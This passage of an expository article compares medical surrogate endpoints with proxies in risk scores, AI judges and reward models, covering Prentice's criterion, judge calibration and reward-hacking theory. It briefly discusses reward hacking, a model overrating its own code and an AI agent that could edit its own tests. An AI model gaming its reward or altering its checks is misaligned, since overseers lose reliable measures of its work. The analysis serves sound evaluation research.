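A much simpler version of the calculation shows how the chance of the paradox depends on the size of the shifts between studies. Suppose that in Study A each extra point on the surrogate came with 2 more points on the outcome, with or without treatment. In Study B the treatment raises the surrogate by 1.5 points, so it should raise the outcome by 3. The paradox appears if the curve for treated patients has dropped by more than 3 points relative to the curve for untreated patients. If such shifts are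 normally distributed around zero, the chance of this is about 0.1% with a standard deviation of 1 point, 7% with 2 points, and 23% with 4 points.

With a single earlier study, the data can't show which of these standard deviations is right, so the researcher has to choose one. Hsiao and Parast regard this as a significant limitation. Their 2026 method uses several completed trials to estimate how much the curves vary. It then simulates outcomes for the new trial, for instance 500 times, and counts how often the treatment does harm. They apply it to trials of schizophrenia treatments.

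This replaces the researcher's guess with the assumption that the new trial's curves vary around the same average, and by the same amount, as those of the completed trials. That is reasonable for another drug of a familiar type, but it would not have protected patients from a drug with a kind of side effect that none of the earlier drugs had. The method also needs enough completed trials to estimate the variation well, and the proof that its estimate approaches the right answer assumes that the number of trials grows without limit.

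The method also treats data from a trial's two groups as independent. If a new trial has sicker patients, both curves may fall together, and much of that shift would cancel out when researchers compare the groups. Simulating the curves separately could then make the paradox look more likely than it is.

In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deal with a different unknown, how the same patient would have fared both with and without the treatment. They rescale the surrogate to explain as much as possible of the treatment's effect on individuals in the worst case they consider compatible with the data. If the surrogate indicates the wrong direction of effect in that worst case, the method gives it little or no weight. To apply the result to a new population, Liu and colleagues assume that patients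 with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way in both populations, so only the mix of patients can change. The resilience measures are designed for cases where that assumption fails.

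## Do the tests for surrogate endpoints work on risk scores and rewards?

Prentice's criterion requires that a treatment carry no further information about the outcome once doctors know the surrogate. An auditor can apply the same test with a racial group in place of the treatment and a risk score in place of the surrogate, or with a policy and a reward. The mathematics is easy to adapt, but a proxy can fail the test without misleading anyone, and using one that passes can still mean selecting the wrong patients.

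### One condition with three uses

Let A stand for whatever the analyst is comparing: two treatments, two groups of people or two policies. Prentice's criterion becomes

P(V | U, A) = P(V | U),

which means that V is independent of A given U.

| | Clinical trial | Hospital audit | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A distinguishes | Drug and placebo | Black and white patients | Reference policy and new policy |
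| What the analyst holds fixed | The surrogate | The risk score | The reward |
| What should then be equal | Patients' outcomes | Average illness | Average quality of the answers |

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) connects the trial to the language model by treating an AI judge's score as a surrogate for the quality of an answer. Calibration within groups, which Obermeyer and colleagues used to test for bias, connects the trial to the hospital. This test is slightly weaker than Prentice's criterion because it compares averages instead of whole distributions. A second difference, which matters a lot, is that it holds fixed the score, which is a prediction of U, instead of U itself.

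If the condition holds, two policies whose answers earn the same distribution of rewards must be equally good on average. A developer could then ask experts to grade some of the reference policy's answers, calculate the average quality at each level of reward, and use that curve to judge later policies from their rewards alone. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes the medical version of this method, the surrogate index. The method can fail if the treatment bypasses the surrogate, or if the treatment works through something unobserved that U measures only roughly.

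The causal criteria for surrogates are harder to apply to risk scores and rewards. A treatment affects the outcome only through a strong surrogate, but raising an answer's reward doesn't make the answer better, and sending patients larger bills doesn't make them sicker. Landesberg and Narayan therefore treat the judge's score and the true quality as two measurements of the same answer, with neither causing the other.

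### Auditing an AI judge across policies

Landesberg and Narayan tested the idea on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt. They were the reference policy (an ordinary open model), a copy of it with a different random seed, a larger model, the reference model with different instructions, and a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, was the judge. Scores from GPT-5, a much more expensive model, were treated as the true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

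The researchers used the reference policy's answers to fit a curve f that predicts an answer's quality V from the judge's score U. They then computed the average of V − f(U) for each of the other policies. It was close to zero for three of them, so the curve still worked there. For the deliberately unhelpful policy it was −0.31, which means that its answers were on average much worse than reference answers with similar scores. Every policy answered the same prompts, so different prompts can't explain the failure.

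In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, and the average was −0.065. The model was overrating itself.

This audit is weaker than Prentice's criterion, because answers that the judge overrates can cancel out answers that it underrates. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately, and each subgroup too where fairness is a concern. The subgroup check would amount to running the hospital's audit on a language model. Their experiment also can't detect mistakes that GPT-5 and the judge share.

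Hsiao and Parast's objection to surrogate tests applies here too, because auditing a new policy requires measuring V for that policy. But Landesberg and Narayan recommend only about 50 to 200 expert labels per policy, and grading 200 answers is much easier than following patients for ten years.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also takes the idea of a surrogate from medicine, and its data show that a visible check can be a poor surrogate. The researchers had AI agents write tests for software bugs without seeing the real fixes. A developer who writes a test before a bug is fixed can see only whether the test fails on the faulty code, as it should. The researchers, who had the fixes, counted a test as good if it passed once the fix was in place, gave the same result when repeated, and kept failing after an unrelated change to the code. Of the 722 tests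 that failed on the faulty code, only 28.8% were good.

If the visible result were a sufficient surrogate, nothing else about an agent's work would help to predict whether its test was good. Yan and colleagues had AI judges rate each run from its record. Adding the largest judge's ratings to the visible result raised the chance of ranking a good test above a bad one by about 15 percentage points. When the prediction already used the cost of the run, the gain was only 5 points, and four smaller judges gave no detectable gain. An auditor with only a small judge might have concluded that nothing beyond the result and the cost helped to predict whether a test was good. As Buyse and Molenberghs found in medicine, data can refute this kind of condition but can't prove it.

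### The reverse condition, and why both rarely hold

The earlier discussion of measurement error used a condition that looks very similar. Error is non-differential if

P(U | V, A) = P(U | V).

Equally ill patients then have the same distribution of bills regardless of race, and equally good answers get the same distribution of rewards regardless of which policy produced them. Fairness researchers, who use a score or decision in place of U, say that *sufficiency* holds when V is independent of A given U, and *separation* holds when U is independent of A given V.

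A small example shows how they conflict. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever policy wrote them. Separation then holds.

| Out of 100 answers | Reference policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 80 |
| Correct and approved | 54 | 72 |
| Wrong and approved | 12 | 6 |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 82% | 92% |

An approved answer is more likely to be correct if it came from the better policy, so sufficiency fails. The judge behaves the same way for both policies, but the better one produces fewer wrong answers for the judge to approve by mistake.

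If sufficiency holds, V adds no information about A once U is known, so P(A | U, V) = P(A | U). If separation holds, P(A | U, V) = P(A | V). When both hold, P(A | U = u) equals P(A | V = v) for every pair of values u and v that can occur together. If every pair can occur, all these probabilities are equal, so A is independent of V. Both conditions can therefore hold only in special cases, such as when A is unrelated to the true target or the proxy is perfect.

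*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) credits this incompatibility to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues, who published their results in 2017. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, where the score was calibrated but had unequal error rates. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study what happens when each condition needs to hold only approximately.

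The result implies that if a treatment works and the surrogate measures the outcome imperfectly, with non-differential error, the surrogate will generally fail Prentice's test. Failure becomes more certain as the error becomes better behaved.

### A proxy that fails the test and does no harm

Suppose V is normally distributed with variance 1 in each group, with mean 0 for untreated patients and 1 for treated patients. The proxy U is V plus independent noise, also with variance 1, so its error is classical, the mildest kind.

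Since V and the noise vary by the same amount, the best guess of V is halfway between the observed U and the average of the patient's group:

E[V | U = u, A] = (u + average of V in that group) / 2.

At U = 1, expected V is 0.5 for an untreated patient and 1 for a treated one, so the proxy U fails Prentice's test. But the treatment raises the averages of U and V by 1 each, so a trial that measured only U would still estimate the effect on V correctly, although it would need more patients because of the noise in U.

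An untreated patient with U = 1 is above average for the group, probably in part by luck, while a treated patient with U = 1 is exactly average. Similarly, if one group of patients is sicker than another, its members will tend to be sicker than people in the other group with the same bill, even if the bills are equally accurate for everyone. Answers from a better policy will also tend to be better than answers from a worse policy that get the same reward. An auditor could easily mistake any of these gaps for bias.

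The problem goes away if we hold fixed a calibrated prediction of U instead of U itself, because a prediction made a year in advance can't include the luck in next year's bill. The measurement-error equations showed that if the prediction is calibrated within groups, the groups' true averages at a given score can differ only if their average errors differ. With classical error, the average errors are the same, so the proxy passes the test.

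The hospital audit did this by comparing patients with the same predicted cost. Comparing patients with the same actual bills would probably have exaggerated the bias, because Black patients in the data were sicker on average.

The tests are harder to apply to a reward, because the score for an answer already includes the error for that answer. The closest equivalent to a prediction would be a policy's average reward over many answers to the same prompt, which would mostly average out errors unrelated to the policy. If two policies had the same average reward on a prompt but one gave worse answers, the reward would be favouring the policy with the worse answers.

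### Which condition fits AI judges?

Researchers who use AI judges have built methods on both conditions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) relies on separation. The method estimates from human labels how often the judge approves wrong answers (p) and rejects correct ones (q), then solves the yes-or-no error formula for the truth:

share of correct answers = (share approved − p) / (1 − p − q).

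In the example above, the judge approves 78% of the better policy's answers, and the formula gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.8, which is right. A method that relies on sufficiency would assume that approved answers are correct 82% of the time and rejected ones 18% of the time, as they were for the reference policy. It would estimate that about 68% of the better policy's answers are correct, and would therefore miss most of the improvement.

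Landesberg and Narayan, whose own method relies on a weak form of sufficiency, found this problem in real data. They took a set of answer pairs in which the first answer won about 51% of the time and changed that share to 30% or 70% in the calibration sample. Their estimates were off by 0.14, while the average error of the separation method stayed below 0.007. When the calibration sample matched the test data, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for the separation method.

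Separation can fail too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well AI judges distinguish correct answers from wrong ones using the quantity 1 − p − q, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The answers came from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
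| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the differences between the two models could be due to chance. In biology they were large, so the judges' error was differential. When Fiedler estimated the error rates once and applied them to both models, one biology comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The formula divides by 1 − p − q, so the bias grows as that quantity shrinks.

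A developer therefore can't tell from theory which condition to rely on. If a new policy gives better answers of the same kind, separation is the more plausible assumption. If it writes in a style that raises the judge's scores, separation fails, and sufficiency usually fails too. The developer can find out only by labeling some answers from each policy, which reduces the savings that made the AI judge attractive.

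### Choosing whom to treat

Most surrogate tests assess whether a treatment helps on average. A hospital with few places also has to decide which patients get them. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a surrogate can look excellent and still be a very poor guide to that decision.

In one of their examples, half of the people have a favourable trait (X = 1) and the other half do not (X = 0). A coin toss decides who gets the treatment (A = 1). With α as the strength of the trait,

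U = A + αX + noise, and V = −A + αX + noise.

The treatment raises the surrogate U by 1 and lowers the true outcome V by 1 for everyone. But the trait raises both, so the correlation between U and V is (α² − 1) / (α² + 5), which is 0.94 when α = 10 and approaches 1 as α grows. Anyone who chose treatments by their effect on U would treat everyone, and so harm them all. Looking at treated and untreated people separately may not help. Xu and colleagues construct another example in which the correlation approaches 1 within each group and the treatment's effects on U and V are still opposite.

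Prentice's test detects the problem in the first example. With α = 10, treated people have an outcome about 1 point lower than untreated people with the same surrogate value.

A stricter requirement is that the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome have the same sign for every kind of person. This is enough if the hospital can treat everyone who would benefit, but not if it has too few places. The numbers below fit another of Xu and colleagues' examples.

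| | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people (X = 0) | +3 | +3 |
| The other half (X = 1) | +5 | +1 |

If the hospital can treat only half of them and chooses by the surrogate, it will treat the people with X = 1, who each gain 1 point. Choosing at random would give an average gain of 2 points per person treated, and treating the other half would give 3. Choosing by the surrogate is therefore worse than choosing at random, even though the treatment helps everyone on both measures.

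Xu and colleagues propose judging a surrogate by the decisions it leads to. They define its *regret* as the value lost compared with the best possible rule, its *gain* as the improvement over treating nobody, and its *efficiency* as the improvement over random assignment. Regret is the same idea as the bound derived from measurement error, applied to treatment effects instead of fixed options.

An analyst can choose the wrong patient even with a proxy that meets Prentice's criterion perfectly. Suppose the outcome V always equals √U, where U is the proxy. The treatment would raise one patient's U from 0 to 4 and another's from 16 to 25. The second patient gains more on the proxy (9 points against 4) but less on the outcome (1 point against 2). An analyst who knows the curve can fix this by converting U into √U before comparing the patients. In the X = 0 and X = 1 example, converting the surrogate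 helps only if the analyst also knows who has the trait.

Scarcity matters just as much for language models. A model usually gives one answer to each prompt, so a reward that is accurate for most answers but wrong about which one is best can still produce a bad result.

### Reward hacking as a surrogate paradox

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that comes close to the surrogate paradox. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before training on a reward. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

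The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable. Training a system on the exact opposite of the true reward would produce terrible behaviour, but Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call it hacking. The comparison with the reference policy separates real failures from merely mediocre results. Under an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy was unhackable only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the newer definition and notes that it is less strict.

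To compare this with the surrogate paradox, let A be the choice between the reference policy and a proxy-optimal policy. The proxy-optimal policy scores at least as high on the proxy as the reference policy, and usually higher. The proxy is positively associated with the true target, yet the true target gets worse, which is the surrogate paradox in its looser form.

The main difference is that a drug company tests a few drugs it hopes will work, whereas training searches a huge number of policies for the one with the highest proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues build that search into their definition of reward hacking, but the surrogate paradox can occur with a treatment that nobody optimised.

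A short calculation connects the definition to Prentice's test. Let m(u) be the average quality of the reference policy's answers at reward u. The change in average quality from the reference policy to the new one is

[E_new m(U) − E_ref m(U)] + E_new[V − m(U)].

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the change that the old curve predicts from the new rewards. The remaining term, which Landesberg and Narayan's audit measures, is how much better or worse the new answers are than reference answers with the same reward. If the old curve is a rising straight line, a higher average reward always predicts an improvement, so reward hacking can happen only if answers with the same reward have become worse. A correlation measured under the reference policy can't rule that out, because it gives no information about answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

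Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. The reasoning is that U has one part that follows V and another that is uncorrelated with V. A policy can raise the uncorrelated part only by behaving differently from the reference policy, and χ² limits how much it can raise it.

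For example, a policy that keeps half of the reference policy's behaviour and does it twice as often has χ² = 1. If r = 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. A policy that keeps a fifth of the behaviour and does it five times as often has χ² = 4. For the same rise in the proxy, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never did, the theorem doesn't apply.

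The researchers tested the definition in five settings, including three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues. In the insulin simulation, they made the patient's health the true target and gave the cost of insulin extra weight in the proxy, which reverses the roles Pan and colleagues chose. The proxy and the true reward were correlated under the reference policy in every setting. The table shows the true reward (higher is better).

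| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty kept the new policy close to the reference policy, in line with the theorem. The results in the last column are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't know which strength to choose. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise a different problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Many proxies can have the same correlation with the true reward, but the penalty method optimises only one of them. Their method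 trains a policy to do well under the worst proxy that the correlation allows, and it beats the penalty method in worst-case performance.

Laidlaw and colleagues cite the hospital study as an example of real-world harm from reward hacking. Whether the case meets their definition depends on the reference policy. It doesn't if the reference policy is to pick patients at random, because in the label experiments ranking by cost found far more illness than random selection would have. It might if the reference policy is to let doctors choose. In either case, the definition compares only the total value of the two policies, not their effects on different groups, so a ranking can be seriously unfair to Black patients without counting as reward hacking.

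## Does a more accurate model serve the true target better?

A model that better predicts the proxy U can be worse at predicting the true target V. Analysts normally measure accuracy on U, and they usually give a model every fact that improves it. A reward model can also rank answers correctly and still be slow to improve the language model it trains, yet developers usually prefer the reward model that agrees most often with human judges.

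### What an extra fact does to a prediction

Suppose one model predicts the proxy from a set of facts X, and a fuller model also uses another fact, Z. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove that adding Z changes the average squared error on the true target by

D − 2C,

where D is the variance in U that Z explains beyond X, and C is the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and V among people with the same X. If the result is negative, the fuller model is better. The theorem assumes that both models predict U as well as their facts allow, so the problem isn't overfitting, and more data won't solve it.

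If the label is correct, U equals V and C equals D, so the change is −D and an extra fact can only help. If the label is biased, C can be much smaller than D, or negative. A negative C means that, among people with the same X, the fuller model tends to give higher scores to people with lower V.

The theorem leads to a sign rule for a model that adds a fixed weight times Z to its prediction. The analyst should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the true target, or the other way round. The same goes for a Z that helps to predict the proxy but has no relation to the true target.

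Let c be the weight on Z in a model of U, and b the weight on Z in a model of V. Then D − 2C equals c(c − 2b) times the average variance of Z given X, which gives the stronger rule that leaving Z out is better whenever b is less than half of c. Z can therefore be informative about the true target and still do harm, because the model of U gives it too much weight.

### Neighbourhoods, arrests and offending

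Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with an invented population in which arrests depend on a person's behaviour and on how heavily police patrol their neighbourhood. People who offended in the past are more likely to offend again. One model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and a second also uses the neighbourhood.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area, the one who lives there has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same record. Living there should therefore lower the person's predicted offending. But heavy policing also makes future arrests more likely, so a model trained on arrests raises the person's score.

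The paper's formulas give the following results if neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and the other links have the strength the researchers chose. Every variable has a variance of 1, so giving everyone the average score would produce a squared error of 1.

| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on future arrests | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Squared error on future behaviour | 0.98 | 1.14 |
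| Correlation of score with future behaviour | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The fuller model predicts arrests better, but it predicts behaviour worse than giving everyone the same score would. It gives neighbourhood a weight of 0.37, although the right weight for predicting behaviour is −0.08.

In this population, we would leave neighbourhood out under the sign rule if its correlation with behaviour were below about 0.09. The stronger rule shows that leaving it out is better up to about 0.38.

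The researchers then used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The records included rearrests but not reoffending, so the researchers simulated the reoffending. They varied how likely people arrested in heavily policed districts were to reoffend, compared with people of the same age and arrest record elsewhere. The smaller model ranked people better when those in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend, and the fuller model ranked people better when they were sufficiently more likely to. Which model is better therefore depends on an assumption that the simulation can't verify for the county.

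### Predicting cost without past costs

The hospital case is a better test because researchers had a measure of illness as well as cost. Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic patient records that approximate the statistical relationships in the real ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on these records to predict future cost. The larger model had 150 predictors. The smaller one left out past costs and demographic facts and had 128 predictors, all describing current health.

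Patients counted as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more high-need patients and more Black patients than the larger one. A hospital with only cost labels could therefore have improved both fairness and its accuracy at finding high-need patients by using less information.

The comparison doesn't show which omissions caused the harm. The fuller model also included race, which the commercial software's developers had left out, so a hospital using that software might gain less from the same change.

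*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found a related pattern by adding label bias to standard datasets. The bias damaged fairness most in four datasets whose features were strongly correlated with group membership. In two others, including the COMPAS data, even the largest amount of bias made no significant difference. This is consistent with the measurement-error equations, since a model can copy only the part of the error that its inputs predict. Removing features that reveal the group can therefore help.

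It is hard to choose what to remove without the true target. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes that experts write down criteria relevant to the true target, and that the model predict from a representation built on those criteria. This keeps out many irrelevant facts, but it relies on the experts to choose good criteria.

### When more information does help

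Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that the usual advice is right if the label equals the true target plus noise that is independent of all the model's inputs. Such noise doesn't change which inputs are useful or how much weight each should get.

The advice also holds for yes-or-no labels if mistakes depend only on the true answer. Let J = 1 − p − q, where p and q are the two error rates. Substituting the yes-or-no error formula into the theorem gives a change of −J(2 − J) times the variance in predicted V that Z adds. If J is above zero, this change is never positive, so an extra fact can't make the predictions worse.

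Something similar seems to be true of automatic checkers that reward language models. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with corrupted test results. Some corruptions affected single tests, others every test of an answer or every answer in a group. But the researchers drew new errors each time a task came up, so the models had no lasting error to exploit. The systematic errors that Egashira and colleagues studied, by contrast, could delay training, stop it at a low level or make it collapse.

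### What ranking accuracy predicts

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which it gives the preferred answer a higher score than the alternatives. Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

Ranking accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers per prompt. Their scores on the accuracy-based benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

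The same benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less precisely. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a language model. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results, but some of the top scorers gave little or no improvement because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

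Other experiments disagree about how strongly a reward model's accuracy correlates with the trained policy's performance. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by randomly flipping different shares of the training labels, and treated each in turn as the truth. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 published reward models, again using another reward model as the truth. The correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

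The choice of reward models probably explains part of the difference. Wen and colleagues' models differed mainly in how much random error their training data contained. Different developers trained the published models on different data, so two models could be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. The published models' accuracies also ranged only from 78% to 86%, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

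One of the 13 reward models shows how much the starting policy matters. It ranked 82.8% of the test pairs correctly, making it the sixth most accurate. The table shows how much each language model's true reward rose after training with this reward model.

| Language model | Gain with this reward model | Gains with the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
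| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 |

It was the best teacher for OLMo, by a small margin, and the worst for the other three models. The least accurate reward model in the set came second for both OLMo and the larger Llama model. No measure that ignores the starting policy could have predicted all of these results.

### How correct rewards can slow training

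One reason for these results is that reinforcement learning needs noticeable differences between rewards. A reward model can rank every answer correctly but give almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is then slow, however accurate the ranking.

The researchers tested this by compressing the scores of the reward model that served as the true reward, without changing their order. Training on this perfectly accurate reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. All the rewards were on the same overall scale, so units alone don't explain the difference. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner with the inaccurate models and could start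 to fall.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF (2024)* also reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. The researchers judged quality using models they had selected for accuracy.

Shang and colleagues identify another cause, which can slow training even when the reward is exactly right. They study policy gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps to increase its average reward. In their simplest case, each answer has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Training changes the logit at the rate

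probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare but much better one. One of their simulations has one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and three bad ones. The last column shows what happens if the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer the same score as the bad ones.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Initial change in logit, correct reward | Initial change in logit, mediocre answer scored −1 |
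|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the correct reward, the policy's average reward starts at 0, and the mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the excellent one's. The excellent answer becomes less likely at first, because the mediocre answer takes up so much of the probability. As the policy converges on the mediocre answer, its average reward approaches 0.8. The excellent answer is then only 0.2 better than average and very rare, so its logit hardly grows and training stalls.

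With the incorrect reward, the average starts at −0.9 and only the excellent answer is above it, so the probability of that answer rises from the beginning. The less accurate reward therefore improves the policy faster.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the excellent answer starts with a small probability p, training on the correct reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training on the incorrect one takes at most on the order of 1/p. But making the excellent answer a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio between these times only about threefold.

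The proofs assume a much simpler setting than a real language model, with one prompt, fixed features for each answer, and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The main theorem also assumes that the answers have nothing in common, so making one more likely doesn't directly help another. If the mediocre answer resembles the excellent one, learning it can help the model learn the excellent one, so giving it a low reward may be a mistake.

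### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The same analysis lets Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on training instead of their size.

| Error in the reward | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because training can lead to reward hacking |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
| A bad answer's score is wrong but below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, because the answer doesn't become more likely |
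| An answer that the policy almost never gives has the wrong score | Harmless for a limited amount of training |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Sometimes helpful, because training moves past it |

A modified version of ranking accuracy, based on this classification, does not count a mistake if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average reward. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still weak.

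They also tested whether partial credit helps. The model had to follow two additional instructions in each prompt, and one reward gave half a point for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one. Rewarding only answers that followed both sometimes solved the problem. In the setting they highlight, however, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs with this stricter reward, and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit is therefore risky when fully correct answers are rare.

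### Fit to the proxy and fit to the truth

The results on risk scores and rewards both show that a better accuracy figure doesn't guarantee a better outcome, but they concern different gaps. Adding neighbourhood to the arrest model reduces the learning gap, S − U, but increases the total error, S − V, because the smaller model's failure to account for neighbourhood had been cancelling part of the error in the arrest records. The work on rewards concerns the measurement gap, U − V, and shows that a reward closer to the truth can produce a worse policy when training is limited.

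The result on extra facts also applies to reward models, because they are prediction models trained on human judgments. If people approve of long answers more than their quality justifies, a reward model that uses length will predict approval better but may predict quality worse. Its ranking accuracy will rise as long as the test labels come from people with the same preference. Length is harder to remove than a column in a patient's record, because the reward model's input is the whole answer.

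The mediocre-answer problem doesn't arise in the hospital, because the software scores every patient and picks the highest-scoring ones, as best-of-n sampling does with finished answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Likewise, no ranking can find the sickest patients better than one that orders them correctly by illness.

The two cases also need different checks. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true target for a small group of people, even one too small to train a model, and using those measurements to compare sets of features. A developer can check a reward model against expert grades in the same way, but still has to train the intended language model with it to find out how well the reward model teaches.

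## What changes when a system searches for high scores or can alter them?

A hospital's risk score ranks existing patients using past bills. A language model in training writes new answers until some of them score well, and an AI agent may be able to interfere with the program that scores it. These examples differ in both search and influence, and those two differences don't match the division between the two fields, although together they look like the clearest break between the two failures.

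| | Chooses among existing options | Searches for new ones |
|---|---|---|
| The choice leaves the measurements alone | A hospital ranking used once | A language model trained on a fixed reward model |
| The choice affects the measurements | Police patrols that produce arrest records | An AI agent that can edit its own tests |

A wider search for high scores is more likely to find an option with an extreme error, so searching changes which errors matter. When a system can alter scores, the errors themselves can change, and the same person or answer can have a different e under a different policy.

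### Four ways a proxy can fail under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and its target to collapse. The table applies their four mechanisms to the cases compared here.

| Mechanism | What happens | Risk scores | Reward-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Top scorers tend to have lucky errors | Weak if the hospital ranks by predicted cost, stronger if it ranks by past bills | Common when a checker makes random mistakes |
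| Extremal | The proxy stops tracking the target at extreme scores | Limited to the most unusual people on the list | Common, because training reaches answers unlike any that people rated |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy but not the target | A place in the programme may raise a patient's later bills | Padding raises the reward of an answer without improving it |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Loan applicants adjust what the lender sees | The model exploits gaps in its reward |

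The last entry depends on treating the model as an agent with aims. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", in which a regulator rewards an agent for a metric and the agent breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Reward training fits that description well. A reader who doubts that models have aims can attribute the same behaviour to the extremal or causal mechanism.

The hospital's original bias is harder to classify. As in the regressional mechanism, selecting on U favours people with a high e as well as people with a high V, and white patients had the higher e. But Manheim and Garrabrant model e as random noise and require optimisation to cause the collapse, whereas the bias in medical spending existed before the ranking.

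### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose the true value V and the error e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy U = V + e then has variance 2. Since V and e contribute equally to U, the best estimate of V given U is U/2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 proxy scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The true value of the option with that score averages half as much, about 1.77.

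| Number of options | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
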